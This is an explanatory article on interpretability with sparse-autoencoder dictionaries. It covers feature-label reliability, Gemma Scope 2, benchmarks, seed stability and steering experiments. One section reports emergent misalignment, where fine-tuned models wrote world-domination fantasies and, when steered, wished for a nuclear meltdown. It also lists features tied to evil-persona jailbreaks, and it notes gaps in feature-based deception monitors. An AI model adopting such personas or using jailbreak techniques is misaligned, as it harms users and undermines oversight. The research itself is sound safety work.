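When Chen evened out the marks, the Llama scorer's accuracy barely changed, so it had apparently not been exploiting them. The finding doesn't show that existing rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. But a score of 0.84 is less impressive when counting gets 0.97, so users should want to see such a baseline next to any score.

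High average label scores are also weak evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the label scores were similar to those for trained models.

None of this gives a simple error rate for the labels themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closest, with a human review of 100 cases in which a new labelling model's output had scored zero against an existing label. Poor existing labels caused the zero score in 43.5% of the cases, and errors by the new model caused it in 27%. In one case, Neuronpedia's label described technical and computational terms, but the feature activates on "rather than" and "not". The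 sample contained only disagreements, so the overall share of bad labels is presumably lower than 43.5%.

### Labels from the strongest activations

The labelling model usually reads only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and these can be unrepresentative. Paulo and colleagues found that labels made this way were concise and good at excluding non-activating text, but missed many passages that activated the feature more weakly. Labels based on examples from the whole activation range covered more of those passages but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

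The strongest examples can also leave out whole languages. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 3 27B using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Software can convert between them without loss, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in their letters. Karne picked features that had a label about content and activated on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, then checked whether they activated on other versions of the sentence.

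At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of English rewordings, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The English figure is biased low because Karne had selected the features partly for activating on the English originals. This selection doesn't bias the comparison between the two alphabets. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" activated on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

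In a manual check, the labels were largely accurate on their own top examples, and labels from a second model showed the same pattern. The label "Olympic athletes" is still too broad, because the feature can miss the same content in another script and a reader can't tell that from the label.

### What a feature responds to and what it does

A label can describe every activating text correctly and still be useless for steering. Automatic labels have had this problem from the start. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the GPT-4 descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

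*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases labels on a feature's effects. One of its methods gives the labelling model a list of tokens the feature promotes, like the one on a dashboard. The other amplifies the feature on a few prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

To test a label, a judge model read three sets of steered text, only one of which came from the labeled feature, and chose the set that best matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with labels from activating texts and 56.5% with labels from promoted tokens. Labels from activating texts were better at predicting what activates a feature. Labels that combined the sources did best on both tests, and with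 them the judge chose correctly about 66% of the time.

The two kinds of label often complement each other. For example, one feature activates on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. A reader would need both labels to guess that it relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared both labels for 100 features and found them similar in 41% of cases and unrelated in 13%. In the rest, one label was more general than the other or described a different aspect of the same feature.

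Output labels also helped them find text that activates seemingly dead features. They took 1,850 features that were dead according to Neuronpedia's data and built prompts from the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. So even when a feature truly has no recorded activations, the reason may be only that the sample lacked the right text.

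Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the distinction into a way of choosing features. Their input score is the share of a feature's top activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens it promotes most. Their output score measures what happens when they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,":

output score = P(steered) − P(unsteered), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

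Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 promoted tokens in the model's prediction, r is that token's rank, and V is the vocabulary size. For a token near the top of the ranking, r/V is almost zero, so the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

One feature for the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Its label would look excellent, but steering with it had no recognisable effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few of the sampled features scored high on both measures. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. About 60% of the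 features had an output score below 0.01, and removing them made steering with the rest noticeably more effective.

Arad and colleagues then applied the filter to AxBench, a test of steering methods that Wu and colleagues had published earlier in 2025. Its scores combine whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. The results are for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B:

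| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Dictionary features, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Dictionary features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, as AxBench reported | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against AxBench's published figures. The filter raised the score by less when compared with their own unfiltered run: 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. AxBench assigns one feature to each concept, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average, while the figures for the other methods cover every concept. The filter clearly helps people avoid features that can't steer, but the table is weaker evidence that dictionary features beat differences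 of means. Asking the model in the prompt still worked about twice as well.

The output score may not be the best filter either, since *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports better steering on three models when features are selected with a different measure of how they change the output. Some features also have no single effect to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and found that its effects on the output rarely shared one direction. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word affects different tokens depending on the word. An output label for such a feature based on a few prompts would be wrong for most others.

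### When labels are only search aids

Automatic labels can be defended on the grounds that nobody should treat them as findings. Lin presents them as a way to understand a feature quickly without reading its top texts, and says they often fail. Some researchers are this cautious. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use tools, uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only to cross-check its own labels.

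This is a good defence for someone who searches for "cat", opens five dashboards and tests each feature on new text, because a wrong label then wastes only a few minutes. Better tools could make such checking routine. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), AI agents proposed competing labels and tested them on targeted prompts, which produced better labels than a single attempt did.

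The defence is much weaker when a search finds nothing, because the user then has no dashboard to check. It also fails when people use labels as data. The "rather than" feature's bad label served as the correct answer in a test of another model, so a better description counted as an error. Attribution graphs have a similar problem, because a reader may go through dozens of labels in a few minutes and is unlikely to test them all.

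Monitoring is the most worrying case. Someone might pick a feature labeled "deception", confirm that it activates on a few English lies, and set an alarm to go off when it activates again. That check would not show whether the feature, like those in Karne's test, often misses the same content in Serbian.

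## Gemma Scope 2: a laboratory's dictionaries released for all

Few people can replace a dictionary of model features, although anyone can replace a bad label in it. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models. The team believes this is the largest release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory to date, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

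### What the release contains

Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a pretrained version, which continues a text, and an instruction-tuned version, which replies as a chatbot. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists dictionaries for every layer of all ten models. They cover each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, and there are also transcoders for the MLP. All of these come in two widths (about 16,000 or 262,000 features) and two levels of sparsity.

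That makes 12 sparse autoencoders and 8 transcoders per layer, since the transcoders also come with and without an extra linear path from input to output. The five sizes have 188 layers in total, so this part of the release should contain about 7,500 dictionaries and roughly a billion features. Many of these features must be near-duplicates, because several dictionaries cover the same activations. Neuronpedia hosted about 64 million features in January 2026, a small fraction of the total.

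At four layers of each model, users have a wider choice of dictionaries, and those for the residual stream have up to a million features each. The release also includes crosscoders, which describe the residual stream at those four layers with one shared set of features. The two smallest models also have cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers.

The first Gemma Scope, from 2024, had more than 2,000 sparse autoencoders when Lieberum and colleagues counted every sparsity level. The main differences are these:

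| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes |
| Chat versions | Three layers of 9B | Every layer of every size |
| Text for the chat dictionaries | Ordinary documents formatted as user prompts | Users' prompts with the model's own replies |
| Transcoders | One set, for 2B | Every layer of every model |

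The new dictionaries also use a different training method, Matryoshka training, in which the first part of a dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and so do successively larger parts. This is meant to reduce *feature absorption*, in which a general feature doesn't activate in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because the snake feature already implies the S. Google DeepMind also added a penalty on features that activate very often, which eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens.

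Altogether, the team trained more than a trillion parameters. The weights have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, so anyone can use, change and redistribute them, even commercially, as long as they give credit. The Gemma models have separate terms.

### From the download to a dashboard

Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the Hugging Face page for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, sorts the files into folders. The folder resid_post has the widest choice of residual-stream dictionaries, for four layers, and resid_post_all has a smaller choice for every layer. Users can load a dictionary with one SAELens command by giving a release name and a dictionary name. The page's example loads "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small" from the resid_post release. L0 is the number of features active on a token, and "small" means 10 to 20.

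The example probably doesn't work, because the technical paper lists four layers for this model (9, 17, 22 and 29), and layer 12 belongs to the lists for the 270M and 12B models. The page also describes the folder as containing dictionaries for the 270M model, so someone presumably copied the text from that model's page. Users can look for layer 12 in resid_post_all. The example also differs from Google's recommendation for most purposes, a width of 64k or 256k and a medium L0 of 30 to 60.

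After loading the dictionary, the user runs Gemma 3 4B, collects the residual stream at the chosen layer's output, and passes it through the encoder. Each value in the encoder's output belongs to one feature, and its position is that feature's number. If Neuronpedia hosts the dictionary, the same number identifies the feature's dashboard.

However, Neuronpedia uses different names for the dictionaries. Its *Gemma-3-27B* page lists one as 16-gemmascope-2-res-16k, a name that gives the layer, release, site and width but not the L0. Google released several dictionaries of that width for that layer, and feature 500 in one is unrelated to feature 500 in another. Users should therefore check that the L0 in the downloaded settings file matches the one on Neuronpedia before they trust a dashboard.

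SAELens also loads dictionaries from other sources. OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, released Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B in October 2024, and Alibaba released Qwen-Scope in May 2026. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites both, as well as Gemma Scope 2. EleutherAI published transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B on Hugging Face alongside *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025). Individuals also contribute dictionaries, and the example release in SAELens's loading instructions is still a set that Joseph Bloom made for GPT-2 small.

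### Choosing between dictionaries

Users need a way to compare the many dictionaries trained on the same activations. The standard tool is SAEBench, a set of eight tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied to more than 200 dictionaries of seven types. Neuronpedia hosts the results.

| Test | What a good dictionary allows |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well when the reconstruction replaces the real activation |
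| Automated interpretability | A language model can use a feature's label to predict where it activates |
| Sparse probing | One or a few features are enough to recognise a known concept, such as a profession |
| Feature absorption | General features activate on all their cases |
| RAVEL | Changing some features moves Paris to Japan but leaves its language French |
| Unlearning | Suppressing some features removes knowledge of hazardous biology and little else |
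| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting the features for one category harms recognition of that category only |

The first test uses the model's prediction error, or loss:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the normal loss, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. If these are 2, 2.5 and 12, the score is (2.5 − 12)/(2 − 12) = 0.95.

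Developers had mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, but Karvonen and colleagues found that this poorly predicted results on the other tests. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but did best on five of the eight tests. Larger dictionaries had better reconstructions and labels, but with most types, the larger ones were worse at keeping concepts separate. No single L0 was best on every test, though 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. The researchers advise against combining the tests into one score because users want different things.

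SAEBench is much less useful for choosing between similar dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the benchmark's tests five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. One version of targeted probe perturbation averaged 0.094, and two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable from a single run of each. Some versions of this test and of spurious correlation removal also gave lower scores the longer a dictionary had trained. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, recommends dropping both tests.

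This weakens the case for Matryoshka dictionaries, because those are two of the five tests on which they had scored best. Their good results on sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption remain, although Chanin did not audit the absorption test. Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and on several of the others each seed gave a different best variant. The most reliable test was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

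*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead tests dictionaries on artificial activations built from known features. A dictionary that fails this test is unlikely to work on a real model, but passing is weaker evidence, since real activations may not be built that way.

### Would another training run find the same features?

A link to a Neuronpedia feature always leads to the same direction. But another team that trains a dictionary on the same activations would often not find that feature, though it should if the feature is part of how the model works.

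Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired the features to maximize their overall similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared, and the share fell to 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

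More training runs helped only a little. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had excellent labels. One, which activates on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, has a detection score of 0.865, but its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. So neither a clear label nor a high score is evidence that another run would find the same feature.

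Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that much better consistency is possible. They report 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest feature values for each token. This figure is the average similarity of the matched pairs, not the share of features that recur. The average would be 0.80 if, for example, 60% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.53, so the two results are compatible. Song and colleagues also prove that two runs must find the same features under certain conditions, including perfect reconstruction, which real dictionaries don't achieve.

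The largest study gives a more encouraging picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. They took each feature in one dictionary and counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of them and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. They also compared several types of autoencoder, including JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own activation threshold and is the type in both Gemma Scope releases:

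| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the dictionaries are smaller and the rule for a match is looser. Both studies found standard autoencoders more stable than TopK ones, so users who want TopK's better reconstruction have to give up some stability.

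Unstable features also seem to matter less. Deleting them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many to compensate for their lower activity. Many unstable features respond to fragments of words. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

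However, each run's unstable features, taken together, cover much the same part of activation space, so they are not just noise. Suppose that activations vary freely in three dimensions. Any three perpendicular directions describe them equally well, so one run may learn a direction that lies at equal angles to all three directions from another run. Its similarity to each is then only 0.58, so it counts as missing from the other run, although both dictionaries contain the same information. For such features, the region is reproducible, but the individual direction and its label depend partly on chance in training.

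Users of the first Gemma Scope could not check whether a feature recurs across seeds, because every dictionary started from the same seed, as Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries trained from extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at the four main layers of each model. Anyone relying on a feature from one of these dictionaries can search the others for a similar direction with a few lines of code.

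### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Good scores may also come from having so many features rather than from learning anything about the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training partly random dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In their main comparison, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These restricted dictionaries scored nearly as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL.

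A similarity of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so the restriction leaves considerable room for learning. Freezing the decoder completely lowered the share of variance explained from 0.85 to 0.58, and RAVEL scores from above 0.7 to about 0.6, so training clearly improves some things. Sparse probing often failed to show this improvement. At one sparsity level, for example, the frozen and normal dictionaries both scored 0.70.

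Korznikov and colleagues also ran an artificial test with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. They missed nearly all the rare ones. The researchers present all this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

Recurrence across seeds may be a better test. Heap and colleagues showed that dictionaries trained on models with random weights can get good label scores. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this on a GPT-2 with random weights, but found that hardly any of its features were stable across seeds. A feature that recurs in many runs is therefore much more likely to reflect something the model learned than one that only has a convincing label.

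### Why Google DeepMind released them anyway

Earlier in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had tested dictionaries on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and got disappointing results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared dictionary features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation and learns the weights from labelled examples.

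The training set had about 4,000 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals), and others contained harmful text but only asked for something innocent, such as its word count. The final test used different sources, different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks. The researchers expected features to do well on this test, because a classifier based on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

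The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new types of prompts. No single feature could fit even the training set. About 20 features together fit it but did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the dictionary further on chats closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe given the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation also did worse, so the dictionary had probably lost relevant information. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many, or it may have one that the dictionary failed to learn.

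The features helped reveal faults in the data, such as formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, including whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the comparison, and the correction may have helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could detect such problems about as well, and that adding dictionary features to a set of ordinary classifiers brought no consistent improvement.

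Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, and their team stopped giving priority to basic research on them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later described a broader change of strategy, in which the team would work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on test tasks instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It would start with simple methods such as prompting, probes and steering, and use complex ones only when those failed. As an example, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

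Releasing Gemma Scope 2 is more consistent with this than it may seem. A linear probe can only detect what a researcher has already labelled, so it is little help when a model behaves strangely and nobody knows why. Smith and colleagues still recommended dictionaries for such cases. According to the technical paper, the team hopes the release will be used for work including debugging and large-scale circuit analysis, and is less interested in new types of autoencoder. The team said that good research with the first release had encouraged it to make a second. The negative study also improved the new release, because the team followed its advice to train on ordinary text first and then on chats when making the new chat dictionaries.

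The release also lets outsiders test whether the team's pessimism about dictionaries is justified. Google DeepMind's list of open problems includes finding practical tasks on which dictionaries can compete with simple methods.

### One layer of a small model

Free dictionaries seem to concentrate research on the models that have them. Nobody appears to have counted interpretability papers by model, but the studies in this section offer some evidence. SAEBench, Chanin's audit and the study of random baselines by Korznikov and colleagues all ran their main tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Layer 12 is also the only layer of that model for which the first Gemma Scope offered all seven dictionary widths.

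Using the same layer makes results easier to compare, but they may not hold elsewhere. For example, Matryoshka dictionaries' advantage at removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representations of the concepts in the test. That explanation is plausible, but results from more models would make it easier to judge.

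Gaps in the supply of public dictionaries also affect what researchers can study. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared models' own MLP units with features from public dictionaries, but reported no known public transcoders for three of its models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers who return to studying neurons avoid this problem because neurons are already part of every model.

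Cost explains only part of the concentration, because a single dictionary is affordable. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one A100, a common data-centre processor. A university group studying one layer could therefore train its own dictionary on a less popular model, and a second one with a different random seed to see which features recur.

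## The Eiffel Tower Llama: repeating a famous demonstration

Small teams sometimes train their own dictionaries, which other people may then use for a different purpose. In May 2025, Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen were using dictionaries they had trained for two chat models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, to study why training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave maliciously in general. That November, David Louapre of Hugging Face used the Llama dictionaries to make a model keep bringing up the Eiffel Tower.

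### The misaligned-persona dictionaries

Betley and colleagues had discovered *emergent misalignment* earlier in 2025. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small dataset) to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on unrelated topics too. Some wrote fantasies of world domination or chose Hitler as a dinner guest. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, produced the same effect with bad medical advice and looked for the features responsible for it.

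Arditi and Chen's dictionaries cover every fourth layer and have 131,072 features each, about 64 of which are active on any given token. The training text was about 70% ordinary documents and 30% chats, plus 0.5% insecure code and bad medical advice. They included chats because they suspected the effect involves the model's representation of itself as an assistant. A later comparison supported this choice, since dictionaries trained on ordinary documents yielded far fewer relevant features than those trained on chats.

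To find what had changed, they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same medical questions. They recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, when the model has read the whole question but written nothing, and subtracted the averages:

δ = (mean activation of the fine-tuned model) − (mean activation of the original model)

They then calculated the cosine similarity between δ and each feature's decoder column, and kept the 200 features with the highest values. δ is a difference of means, so it could serve as a steering vector by itself, but the dictionary breaks it down into parts that people can read about and test separately.

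Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a label for each candidate and rated its relevance to misalignment from 0 to 10. Arditi and Chen also steered with each candidate while the model answered 32 questions with two options, such as whether to return a lost wallet containing $500. They measured how much the probability of the bad answer changed. This test is cheap but crude, because a feature that merely favours the letter A would also change the answers. In Llama, the features with the largest effects were mostly in layers 7 to 11. The researchers chose layer 11 and picked ten features by hand, including these:

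| Feature | Similarity to δ | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 127533 | 0.134 | Text just before a discriminatory quotation |
| 78960 | 0.127 | The casual tone of supposedly uncensored AI replies |
| 33274 | 0.119 | Opposites, including "AntiGPT" jailbreaks |
| 16205 | 0.090 | Gaslighting and other emotional manipulation |
| 87027 | 0.081 | Jailbreaks that ask for an evil persona |
| 110281 | 0.080 | Requests for nonsense |

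These similarities are clearly larger than chance, although no single feature accounts for much of the change. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

When a user offered to grant Llama one wish, steering with feature 87027 produced a request for a nuclear meltdown. With feature 110281, the model's advice for making a quick buck began with folding a paper clip 17 times to open a rift in time. Removing all ten features from the fine-tuned model made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them.

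The same features also became stronger in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though by less, so part of the increase seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) addresses this with a comparison that cancels out changes due only to the subject matter. It also follows Arditi and Chen in choosing features with labels about jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation and sarcasm.

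### OpenAI's parallel finding

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had meanwhile done a similar study on GPT-4o, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They measured how much each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, steered with the 1,000 most promising features, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

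The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The next three features all involve sarcasm. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

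Both teams found features for persona jailbreaks and for sarcasm, although Arditi and Chen's sarcasm features came from Qwen rather than Llama. The teams used different models, dictionaries and ways of measuring the change, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern isn't an accident of one dictionary. The evidence would be stronger if Arditi and Chen had not picked their ten features by hand, knowing what they were looking for. Wang and colleagues selected features by their effect on behaviour and interpreted them afterwards.

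The OpenAI team also reported that dictionaries had let them make progress faster than simpler methods, a more favourable verdict than Google DeepMind had reached earlier that year. But they described their case as relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and could compare the model just before and after a short fine-tune.

Arditi and Chen stopped their project when they learned of OpenAI's work, but they published their code and dictionaries. This mattered because GPT-4o is proprietary and outsiders cannot run OpenAI's experiments on it. Neuronpedia added dashboards and steering for the Llama and Qwen features in September 2025. Its *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* lists the release under Arditi's name.

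### Choosing a feature for the Eiffel Tower

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge and that Anthropic put online for a day in 2024. He knew of no public reproduction. He chose the Eiffel Tower as his landmark because he lives in Paris.

He searched Neuronpedia's labels for the Eiffel Tower and read the texts that most strongly activated each matching feature. He rejected features for Paris in general, for towers, for famous landmarks, and for word fragments such as "iff". Nineteen features remained, across all seven layers that have dictionaries. A feature in a middle layer seemed best, since early and late features tend to be tied to particular tokens. Anthropic had also used a middle layer, though it never said which. Layer 15 of Llama's 32 layers had only one clear candidate, feature 21576.

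According to Neuronpedia, Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled this feature "Eiffel Tower". The label is easy to confirm, because the texts that activate the feature most are mostly travel plans from chats, and it peaks on "el", the last piece of "Eiffel". It is active on only 0.007% of tokens. The list of tokens it promotes is much less helpful, since it includes "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", each with a score of 0.07.

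### A narrow range of strengths

Louapre first steered the model on Neuronpedia and got confusing results:

| Strength | "Who are you?" | "Give me some ideas for starting a business" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The model says it is a large metal structure | No obvious effect |
| 11 | Repetitive gibberish | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

Neither strength 8 nor strength 11 worked well on both questions. A visitor who tried only the first question would conclude that 8 is a good strength and 11 is too high, while a visitor who tried only the second would conclude the opposite.

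Anthropic usually steered at five to ten times a feature's highest observed value, but that range did not work here. Feature 21576 has a maximum of 4.77, so the equivalent strengths would be about 24 to 48, and almost anything above 20 produced gibberish. Louapre was unsure why Anthropic could go so high. One possible reason is that a feature's maximum is a poor unit for comparing models. Activations at layer 15 of Llama have a norm of roughly 15, so a strength of 48 adds a vector about three times as long as the activation. If the bridge feature's maximum was small compared with the norm of Claude's activations, ten times that maximum could have been a much smaller relative change, but people outside Anthropic would need those norms to check.

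Louapre tried steering strengths from 0 to about 15 on 50 prompts to find the best one. Below 5, the model behaved normally. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but abruptly became less fluent and worse at following instructions. Above 10, it stopped mentioning the tower and wrote strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, a little over half the norm of the activation and 1.8 times the feature's maximum. Even at 8.5, some prompts gave good replies and others failed completely.

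### How the scoring works

Louapre took his scoring method from AxBench, the steering benchmark. A language model, in his case OpenAI's GPT-OSS, gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. For example, a fluent and helpful reply that never mentions the tower gets 0, 2 and 2. A reply that mentions the tower awkwardly and is only partly helpful, but reads well, gets 1, 1 and 2. Both have an arithmetic mean of 1.33, but their harmonic means are 0 and 1.2.

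The score is deliberately harsh because an unsteered model gets close to 0, 2 and 2 on nearly every prompt, so a researcher who maximised the ordinary average would choose a strength of zero. The harmonic mean also penalises the opposite failure, a model that repeats "Eiffel" forever. However, it can take only five values (0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2), which makes it noisy and hard to optimise.

Louapre ran the main test on 400 prompts he had set aside from Alpaca Eval, a public collection of instructions. He compared a model steered at 8.5 with an unsteered model instructed to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered model scored 0.44 and the instructed model scored 1.67.

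The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those averages is about 1.0, much higher than the overall score of 0.44, so the low overall score must come from individual replies with a zero. A reply without any zero scores at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the steered replies scored zero on at least one question.

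Some of these failures may be scoring errors by the judge. Louapre found it rather literal, since it sometimes did not count a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure. But this cannot explain the low fluency scores, which had a correlation of −0.90 with a simple count of repeated three-word sequences.

### Clamping, less repetition and more features

Louapre then tried three ways to improve the result. The first was clamping, the method behind Golden Gate Claude. Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount to it. At a strength of 8.5, both methods bring the feature to about 8.5 on tokens where it is inactive. If the feature is already at 4.77 on a token, addition raises it to about 13, while clamping sets it to 8.5.

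The difference between addition and clamping matters more as the reply goes on. Once the steered model has written about the tower, its own words activate the feature, and addition raises the activation further. Clamping prevents this build-up. It may also counteract later suppression of the concept within the model, though Louapre did not test this. In his experiment, clamping made the model mention the tower more often without reducing fluency or helpfulness. AxBench, by contrast, had found that addition worked better for Gemma models. The different results could come from the models or the concepts, so neither method is a safe default.

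Second, Louapre changed how the model picks its words, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 and adding a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens the model has already written less likely. The text became more fluent and followed instructions better, and the tower appeared as often as before. The penalty limits the loops that steering causes, but it doesn't correct the distorted activations behind them. AxBench had left out a repetition penalty because ordinary users rarely use one.

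Finally, Louapre steered with several Eiffel Tower features at once. A dictionary often splits a concept into several features, so activating only one might give the later layers an unnatural input. He first combined two features, then eight from layers 11 to 23. Testing every combination of eight strengths would have taken too long, so he used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose which combination to test next.

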